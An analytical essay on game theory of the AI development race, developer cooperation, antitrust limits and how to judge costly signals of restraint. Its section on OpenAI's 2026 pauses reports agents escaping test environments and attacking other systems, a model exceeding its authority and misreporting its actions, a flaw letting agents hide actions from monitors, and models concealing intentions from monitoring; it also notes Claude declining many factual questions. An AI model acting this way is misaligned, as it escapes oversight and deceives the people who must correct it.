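|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* | Race | Race | Both hold back |
| Assurance game | *R* > *T* ≥ *P* > *S* | Hold back | Race | Both hold back |
| Deadlock | *T* > *P* > *R* > *S* | Race | Race | Both race |

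In a deadlock, the developers have nothing to negotiate about, because each would rather they both race than both hold back. The public may still want them to hold back, since these payoffs include only the developers' own gains and losses.

Researchers disagree about which game an AI race resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma as a central assumption of people who want their side to race. It argues that they may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites other researchers who call the race a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, because a race makes war and loss of control over AI more likely for everyone. These arguments are mostly about states. A company's payoffs include market share and lawsuits but usually not war, so analysts need separate evidence about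 companies.

### How confident a developer has to be

In an assurance game, a developer's choice depends on *p*, the probability it gives to its rival holding back. Its expected payoffs are:

holding back: *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*

racing: *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*

Holding back is better when *p*(*R* − *T*) is larger than (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*). The left side is what the developer gains by matching a rival's restraint, and the right side is what it loses by holding back alone, each multiplied by its probability. The two are equal at the threshold

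*p*\* = (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

With *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0, the threshold is 2/3, or about 0.67. A developer that sees a 60 percent chance of its rival holding back will therefore race, even though it likes mutual restraint best. If verification lets it notice a racing rival early and resume work, it loses less by holding back alone. If that raises *S* to 1, the threshold falls to 0.5 and the same developer holds back.

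Confidence does not help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Swapping *R* and *T* in the example gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach.

Nobody has measured these payoffs for a real developer. Their order is enough to identify the game, but the threshold depends on their sizes, so the figures above only illustrate how the threshold changes with the payoffs.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

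Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, start from the same comparison of expected payoffs in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) and derive five factors that make cooperation more likely. The factors correspond to *p* and the four payoffs, so the effect of each is easy to see in the example.

| Factor | Change in the example | New threshold | What could cause the change |
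|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | 0.67, but easier to reach | Companies show what they intend and do |
| Shared upside | *R* rises from 4 to 5 | 0.5 | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *S* rises from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Customers stay with a careful company that releases later |
| Low advantage | *T* falls from 3 to 2 | 0.5 | Regulators fine companies that cut corners |
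| Shared downside | *P* falls from 2 to 1 | 0.5 | Courts make developers pay for harm |

The four payoffs happen to have equal effects with these numbers, but the result shows that trust isn't the only thing worth working on. A law that makes cheating less profitable can lead companies to hold back even if they distrust each other as much as before. Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A company that learns its rival now has less to gain from racing has reason to trust it more.

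Askell and colleagues use the theory to explain why pharmaceutical companies do not usually compete by skipping safety tests, even though being first is valuable to them too. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers and regulators can't easily tell how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on other people.

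They also point out that their analysis simplifies a good deal. Companies can invest more or less in safety instead of simply cooperating or defecting, and a company may invest too little because it did not foresee a danger. If an agreement is vague, companies may not be able to tell whether a rival has broken it.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

In an older model, teams choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

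A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
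2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added a risk *ε* of disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from a further cut equals the loss. This happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety (*s* = 1) if that ratio is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*), and rises with *µ*, because skill then decides the race and skipping precautions gains little.

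Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
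| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because it lets a team see when cutting safety would help it win. A team that knows nothing expects a small cut to change the winner only rarely. If the leader knows that a rival is just behind, it knows that a small cut may decide the race. In the model, the leader's safety level is the size of its lead divided by *e*, so a narrow lead is very dangerous.

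In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But if teams already know their own capability, learning about a rival's can reduce the risk. With two teams, *µ* = 0.5 and very low enmity (*e* = 0.1), the risk is about 70 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 19 percent if each also knows the other's. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when *µ* is high and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

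In the model, the race has a finish line and each company chooses its safety level only once. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which companies can respond to one another.

### When firms can watch and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of continuing race. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. The risk never falls as that firm gets further ahead of safety. The firms are "pacing" when they advance exactly as fast as safety does.

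A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* as its rival's capability grows, where *α* is larger than *β*. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*. These two amounts divide the possible levels of risk into three ranges:

- **Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)**, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Permanent pacing isn't, because the firms prefer the extra growth.
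- **Between the two amounts**, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − *g*)*α***, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

This risk is an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing as profitable as it is under the changing risk the firms face.

In the middle range, a prisoner's dilemma can turn into something like an assurance game. Take *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.75 once a firm is ahead of safety. The middle range then runs from 0.5 to 1. If each firm had to choose once and for all between pacing and racing, the payoffs would be *T* = 0.44, *R* = 0.40, *P* = 0.36 and *S* = 0.27, which is a prisoner's dilemma. But if each firm can see its rival speed up and immediately does the same, a firm that starts to race gets only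 0.36, less than the 0.40 from pacing. Mutual pacing can therefore last without a contract, but mutual racing can too, and which of them happens depends on what the firms expect of each other.

In the lowest range the firms are in a deadlock, since both make more profit when both race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm ignores the harm a disaster does to everyone else, so racing in this range could still be terrible for the public.

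Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a risk of 0.75 is high enough to rule out constant racing. Patience also generally helps, because the risk can grow as a race goes on. But if safety is very far behind when the game starts, the leader may still race because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

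Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of a rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. In their example, a firm that secretly starts racing gets 0.36 if its rival notices at once and 0.44 if the rival never notices, so if the delay is long enough, the firm does better by cheating than by pacing. They suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay.

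This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowing a rival's capability often raises the risk. The findings differ mainly because the teams in their model choose once and can't punish anyone, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's move. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if developers learn that a rival is speeding up while they still have time to respond. It might do harm in the last months before a decisive breakthrough.

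### How well the assumptions fit real companies

Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, real developers may disagree about the risk. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how much this matters. In a single round, the payoffs are *T* = 2.4, *P* = 2, *R* = 1 and *S* = 0.6, a deadlock. Over the whole race, two players who always develop safely expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risk does not ruin them. If the chance of ruin is 5 percent, the unsafe players each expect about 65, so racing together is better. If it is 30 percent, they expect about 48, so both would do better to be safe. The order changes at about 13 percent. Two companies that disagree only about this probability could therefore be in different games.

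There are also more than two developers. Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if every rival holds back, and a developer treats its rivals' choices as independent. At the threshold of 0.67, a developer with one rival has to be 67 percent sure that the rival will hold back. With four rivals it has to be about 90 percent sure of each one, and with nine, about 96 percent. This probably overstates the difficulty, because a company a year behind can't do much with a two-month delay, and because each rival is more likely to hold back if it sees the others doing so.

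Developers compete repeatedly, releasing new models every few months, so the threat of retaliation can support cooperation. But if AI systems begin to speed up AI research enormously, as Cotra considers possible, a single lead might decide the race. Askell and colleagues note that such rapid progress would make the race more like a game that the companies play only once.

Governments can change the payoffs directly. If racing always brought a fine worth two points in the assurance game above, *T* would fall to 1 and *P* to 0. Holding back would then be at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did. Existing penalties are far too small to do this. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

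A government can also discourage restraint. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic made it less worthwhile to keep a limit that other suppliers might drop. President Trump has rejected calls to slow down because he thinks China would get ahead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). An American developer that believes him can't count on the US government to restrain its rivals.

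### What developers already do together

The main channel for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. In testimony to Congress, its director, Meserole (2026), listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list leaves out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

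- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats, such as people who try to steal or tamper with models.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also planned to try sharing with developers who weren't members. The update doesn't give figures for how much each company shared or describe what changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether some members mostly received information rather than sharing it. By May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was arguing that companies needed clearer frameworks and legal protection for sharing.

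Sharing information about jailbreaks meets the definition of cooperation, since a company that describes its own weaknesses to competitors takes some risk. But the risk is small and the benefit is considerable, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. Developers could therefore share this information whether the larger race was a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or a deadlock.

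In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each gave the other access with some safeguards relaxed and let it publish the results, including unflattering ones, in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

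The models were already on the market, so neither company delayed a release. That same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, but continued to allow access for safety evaluations. The exercise is therefore good evidence that fierce rivals can inspect each other, which would make an assurance game easier to solve, but weak evidence that either would slow down.

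### Antitrust limits on agreed restraint

Under American competition law, AI developers face less legal risk when they share safety information than when they agree to slow down, though a company may slow down on its own. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of technical data on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, sharing model vulnerabilities and reports of misuse resembles this, but discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development comes closer to an agreement to limit output.

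Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. One of the unnamed antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Most of the experts quoted opposed a special exemption for AI companies, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose whom to ask, so the answers do not measure opinion among antitrust lawyers generally.

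Anthropic proposed a limited legal waiver for talks on safety, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Anthropic's request may be a sign that it sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer in that position should want the right to make binding agreements. It may also be that Anthropic simply had more cautious lawyers, and that Lehane was thinking only of exchanges that are already legal.

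The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller developer Cohere, similarly argued that the leaders' calls for safety could let them set the rules for everyone else, InfoCom reported. Their objection and the payoff analysis could both be right, because the four payoffs don't show whether customers gain or lose.

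Even if the agencies issued guidance, private plaintiffs could still sue and seek three times their losses. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing in public to "pace the frontier". The prospect of such suits lowers *R*, the payoff from mutual restraint. It also discourages companies from telling one another their plans, which keeps *p* low. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need an agreement, because each responds to what it sees the other do. For real companies to do the same, they would need a lawful way to observe one another, perhaps through an outside evaluator.

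The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies were planning a safety standards body without government oversight for late 2026 or early 2027. Askell and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such a body will be enough. They compare the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which most observers consider fairly successful, with the chemical industry's weaker programme. The nuclear scheme may have worked better because a government regulator could monitor it and impose penalties.

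### What would tell the games apart

In all three games, a developer races if it expects its rivals to race, so analysts can't tell which game developers are in by counting releases or measuring how quickly companies build data centres. Analysts need to see how a developer responds when conditions change.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
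| A rival speeds up | Races | Races | Races |
| A rival verifiably slows down | Races | Slows down too | Races |
| Monitoring improves, without penalties | Races | Slows down if it now trusts enough rivals | Races |
| The government proposes an enforceable limit on everyone | Supports it | Supports it | Opposes it |

Public appeals are much less informative. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Altman, Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis expressed support, according to InfoCom. A developer waiting for assurance would publicly support a slowdown, but so would one in a prisoner's dilemma, because it gains whenever its rivals slow down.

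Support for a binding limit is better evidence against a deadlock, though a market leader might support one to keep its lead. Support from a company in third or fourth place would be more convincing, especially if the limit stopped it from catching up. Opposition is ambiguous too, since a developer may want everyone to slow down but think a particular bill is a bad way to do it.

The best test is what a developer does after a rival verifiably slows down. Slowing down in response shows restraint only if the developer could have gone faster, meaning it had a model ready, enough computing capacity and customers waiting. Its position in the race also matters, because in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium the trailing firm races until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it. A trailing developer's speed is therefore not evidence that cooperation has failed.

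A developer that matches its rival's restraint may be in an assurance game, or in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which it fears retaliation. The difference often doesn't matter, because better monitoring helps in both cases, but it does matter if the developer expects to get so far ahead that nobody could retaliate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how an aggressive government could feign restraint, wait until it had a decisive advantage and then break its word. Until it gained such an advantage, a company with similar expectations could behave exactly like one that sincerely preferred to cooperate.

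## Judging whether a developer's statement is credible

A developer that plans to break its word has good reason to sound sincere. Anyone can publish a blog post about caution, so its wording doesn't help an outsider tell sincere developers from insincere ones. Theorists who study this problem look instead at what a speaker gives up or risks by making a statement, and ask whether an insincere speaker would have been willing to do the same.

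### Why cheap statements carry little information

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic idea in 1973 for job applicants, who can show their ability by earning a degree that less able people would find too hard to get. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied it to governments. A government that means its threat and one that is bluffing will both claim to mean it. Observers learn something only if the government takes an action whose drawbacks would deter a bluffer.

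Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are each deciding whether to invite outside inspectors to check every model before release. Each would gain $100 million of business if customers believed it was careful, and inspections cost $20 million, so the careful developer would gain $80 million by inviting them. The careless one would fail an inspection and lose $150 million in cancelled contracts, leaving it $70 million worse off, so it won't invite them. But if the inspectors never visit, both developers gain by inviting them, and analysts can't use the invitation to tell which one is careful.

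Real signals are rarely this clear. If *q* is the probability that a developer is sincere, *a* the chance that a sincere one sends the signal and *b* the chance that an insincere one does, an observer who sees the signal should update to

P(sincere) = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

With *q* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6, the probability rises only from 50 to 60 percent. If *b* is 0.1 instead, it rises to 90 percent. The main task in judging a statement is therefore to estimate *b*, which depends on how hard the signal is to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) defines this as how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for.

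### Four kinds of cost

Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that would embarrass them if they broke it, or sink costs by paying upfront for something, such as moving troops. Quek added two more in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether it depends on the sender's later actions. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

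| Type | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its word pays | A public promise to test every model |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a facility for safety tests |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Paying for continued verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of the money | Research into models that people can interpret |

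A developer that promises to deploy only models it understands can recover some of its spending on interpretability research if it keeps the promise, because the research makes those models easier to repair and to explain to customers. If it breaks the promise, it has less use for the research.

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tied-hands signals but not sunk-cost signals, where the sender takes the loss whether or not it backs down. Fearon's question, whether an insincere actor would have sent the same signal, covers both.

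Many actions combine several types. When a government mobilises its army, it spends money and also becomes more likely to win a war. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) showed that because of this second effect, a government may mobilise as a bluff. Similarly, a developer that builds a data centre for safety tests can also use it to train its next model.

Another weakness of instalment costs is that the sender can stop paying them. Quek suggests that such a signal may need the support of a tied-hands commitment, such as a contract that makes stopping expensive.

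Quek also ran experiments on how people judge signals. High costs made all four types of signal more credible, but low costs helped only when they were reducible. The experiments measured whether people believed a signal, which may differ from whether the belief was justified.

### How CSET read GPT-4 and Claude

In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 describing the model's risks, how the company had tested for them and what it had done about them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought researchers had found the card useful, but that it had been less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier as a modest "research preview", without a comparable safety document, presumably because customers were already using the underlying model. That release set off a rush among competitors.

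They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back until another company released a similarly capable product. They argued that by giving up early revenue, Anthropic showed it wanted to avoid the hurried corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. But Anthropic explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website, and few people noticed.

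Toner was on OpenAI's board when the study came out in October 2023. Altman reportedly complained that it criticised OpenAI and praised a competitor, and that November Toner voted to dismiss him. Her board seat gave her unusual knowledge of one of the two companies, but it is also a reason for readers to check the comparison themselves.

The value of Anthropic's delay as a signal depends on what the company expected to lose by it. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew that a chatbot would attract millions of users within days, so Anthropic may have expected to lose little by holding one back. From December, it could see what it was giving up by waiting. The last three months of the delay are therefore better evidence of restraint than the first few, although Anthropic may also have needed that time to prepare a product.

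### Six questions to ask about a statement

The theory suggests a procedure that an analyst can apply to any developer:

1. What exactly did the developer state or do? Record the date, the models covered and any exceptions.
2. Who would make it pay if it broke its word? Candidates include customers, investors, employees, courts and regulators.
3. When would it pay?
4. How much would it pay, compared with what it would gain by breaking its word?
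5. Could outsiders see the breach?
6. Would the act have been profitable anyway?

An analyst should try to answer the last question using what the company knew when it acted, because an expensive decision may turn out to be profitable by luck.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at this level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*.

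OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited both the attack and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company had halted training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back the largest training run it had ever planned.

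The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor flagged the incident after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

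On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. It had planned to release Astra in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original report did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

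| Question | August halt | September pause | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI state? | It had already stopped training for two weeks | It would stop until it had better safeguards | It would not release the model in October |
| Who would punish a breach? | Nobody, since the halt was over | Employees and the press, if they found out | Customers and the press |
| When would it pay? | It had already paid | After a leak or another escape | Soon after a release |
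| How much did it give up? | Two weeks of training | 11 days of training and internal use | Revenue from a planned product |
| Could outsiders see a breach? | No | Hardly | Yes, if it released the model, but not if it used it internally |
| Was it profitable anyway? | Perhaps, after the July attack | Perhaps, if it prevented a worse escape | Perhaps, if customers would have disliked the model |

News reports can make it hard to tell what a developer has paused or postponed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* identified the postponed training run as Astra's. But that run had not begun, so it cannot have produced Astra, which OpenAI was already testing on 7 August. Accounts of the September pause also differ. Mint reported that OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models, while The Free Press Journal reported that it stopped only training on tasks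 that involve external tools.

OpenAI's case is weakest on visibility. The company disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have thought the pause was still in force. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that earlier in the year the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

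The cost of the pauses is also uncertain. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is about $1.5 billion for 11 days. The September pause can't have wasted that much computing, because many of the machines were serving customers and OpenAI could use others for different work. Some ran agents that searched for ways out of the company's test environments. Losing time to competitors may have hurt OpenAI more than any idle machines did, but nobody outside the company can measure that.

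### Costly restraint or ordinary prudence

On one reading, OpenAI gave up time and revenue for safety while its competitors kept working. The day before its annual developer conference, when most companies would rather talk about new products, it announced that a forthcoming product was deceptive. ARY News reported that OpenAI also planned to monitor its models' reasoning, which would take 20 percent more computing power. This would be an instalment cost, because it would continue long after the news coverage ended.

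The other reading is that OpenAI did what any prudent company would have done to avoid lawsuits and bad products. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Further escapes could have led to more claims against it. OpenAI's own rules also required stronger safeguards before work on Astra could resume, and California law had required it since January to follow its published framework. GPT-6.1 Astra might also have sold poorly, because few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

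John Strand, who owns a security company, was sceptical in Infosecurity Magazine, pointing out that the same developers had been warning others about the need for safeguards for more than a year without adopting them themselves. The August pause also had only a brief effect. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reported that Altman still wanted to make Astra generally available. OpenAI began releasing it less than four weeks later.

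Some of the facts that would help decide between these readings are inside the company:

- **Customer trials.** If people who tried GPT-6.1 Astra preferred it to its predecessor, OpenAI gave up a valuable product. Jain said that the model was less "lazy" about difficult tasks, which customers might have liked.
- **The date of the safety standard.** A standard that OpenAI set before the tests, and that it has applied to other attractive models, would be better evidence of restraint than one it chose afterwards.
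- **Legal advice.** Warnings from lawyers or insurers before the pauses would support the view that liability drove them.
- **The next release.** OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. If Terra is the shelved model with a few repairs, OpenAI lost only a little time.

On the public evidence, the September pause looks most like costly restraint. The agent had reached only a chatbot, and no reported victim was threatening to sue, yet OpenAI stopped much more than the run in which the agent escaped. It also disclosed the incident within five days. The August halt is weaker evidence because OpenAI was responding to an attack that was already public. The shelving is hard to classify because the flaws that made the model unsafe also made it a worse product.

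None of this shows that the safeguards work, since a company may sincerely spend heavily on one that fails. ARY News noted that OpenAI's own research in 2025 found that a model that detects monitoring can learn to hide its intentions in its reasoning.

### Which of the measures for states could a company use?

Patell and Guest discuss a harder case, in which the United States wants to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two problems that also affect companies. The power shift problem is that a country or company may not keep its promise once it becomes much stronger. A fine or a damaged reputation that deters a developer today might not deter it once it has an enormous lead. The type shift problem is that the country's or company's aims may change, for example when a new chief executive takes over.

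Sunk costs are a poor way to signal restraint. A government that plans to attack later gains even more from appearing harmless than a peaceful one does, so it will accept costs at least as high. Similarly, a developer that plans to cut corners may highly value a reputation for safety, because that reputation makes inspections less likely.

Patell and Guest suggest several measures for the United States, most of which a company could adapt:

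| Measure for a state | What a company could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Meet rivals and regulators regularly | Talk is cheap, and competition law limits what rivals can discuss |
| Instructions for AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty | Publish limits on what its models may do | Training does not always make a model obey |
| Hardware that prevents certain capabilities | Accept such limits in the chips it rents | The technology may take several years to develop |
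| Leaders with a record of restraint | Appoint directors who have opposed risky projects | They may leave or change their minds |
| Strict rules for using AI inside government | Require several people to approve risky internal uses | Outsiders can't see whether staff follow the rules |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Tell independent directors about every internal model | Directors can't easily check that the list is complete |
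| A larger role for Congress in decisions on war | Require the board to approve the riskiest training runs | The board may not dare to refuse |
| Assets in escrow | Deposit money that it forfeits if it breaks a promise | The deposit may have to be enormous |
| Weapons that work only in defence | Sell a model that repairs software but refuses to attack it | The same knowledge is useful for both |
| Automatic loss of assets after an attack | Let an outsider lock a model after a breach | A false alarm could shut down the business |

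Escrow, in which a third party holds assets until the sender has kept its promise, suits companies better than states. Patell and Guest worry that a powerful state might take its deposit back by force, whereas a company would have to defy a court. If breaking a promise would bring a developer $2 billion, the deposit has to exceed $4 billion to deter this when the chance of detection is 50 percent, and $20 billion when it is 10 percent. Better monitoring therefore greatly reduces the deposit required.

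Another problem is when to return the deposit, since a developer could wait until it had the money back and then break its word. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could instead keep AI chips in another country indefinitely and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize them. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their chips, so a similar arrangement might need only a contract that lets the chips' owner suspend service after a proven breach. But the owner would lose rent by suspending service, and may also be an investor in the developer.

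The most reliable measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make the promise impossible to break. Deleting a dangerous model would come closer to this than promising not to release it, although the developer could train another. Rivals would also have to be sure that no copy existed, which is very difficult to verify.

A foreign government may not distinguish a company's promise from the intentions of the company's home state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American power. A promise by DeepMind alone might therefore do little to reassure them.

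### Investors and customers as the audience

In Fearon's theory, tied hands work because an audience, often voters, can punish a leader who breaks a promise. A company's main audience is its investors and customers, who may not object to a broken promise. Investors might even reward a chief executive who abandons an expensive pledge to go slowly. Customers are more likely to punish a developer for a model that deletes their files than for one that endangers strangers. CSET therefore warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently than governments do.

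Unlike foreign governments, investors can sue a company that misleads them. American courts generally dismiss lawsuits over vaguely optimistic statements, so a filing that promised no training above a stated level of risk without an outside audit would expose a developer to more liability than a general promise to put safety first. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei pledged to pace development for as long as safety requires. The pledge contains no measurable limit, so a court would have difficulty deciding whether Anthropic had broken it.

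Companies can also rewrite their policies more easily than states can change treaties or laws. A board can replace a safety framework in one meeting, and developers have already weakened their pledges to pause. California requires large developers to publish and explain any important change to their frameworks within 30 days, but this doesn't prevent them from weakening those frameworks. A promise is harder to withdraw if it is in a contract with someone who would be worse off if they released the company from it.

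A law would bind a developer more firmly than its own policy does. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure their systems, and promises proposals on the pace of development "soon". A company risks little by making such general requests. Its support for regulation is more informative when it backs a particular bill whose duties and penalties would hurt its own business.

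### Warnings that advertise the product

A developer that warns its model is dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. Prospect describes such warnings as both sincere concern and public relations, and cites the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its technology and so makes them more believable. For example, legislators who demand protection from a model's extraordinary abilities may help to sell it.

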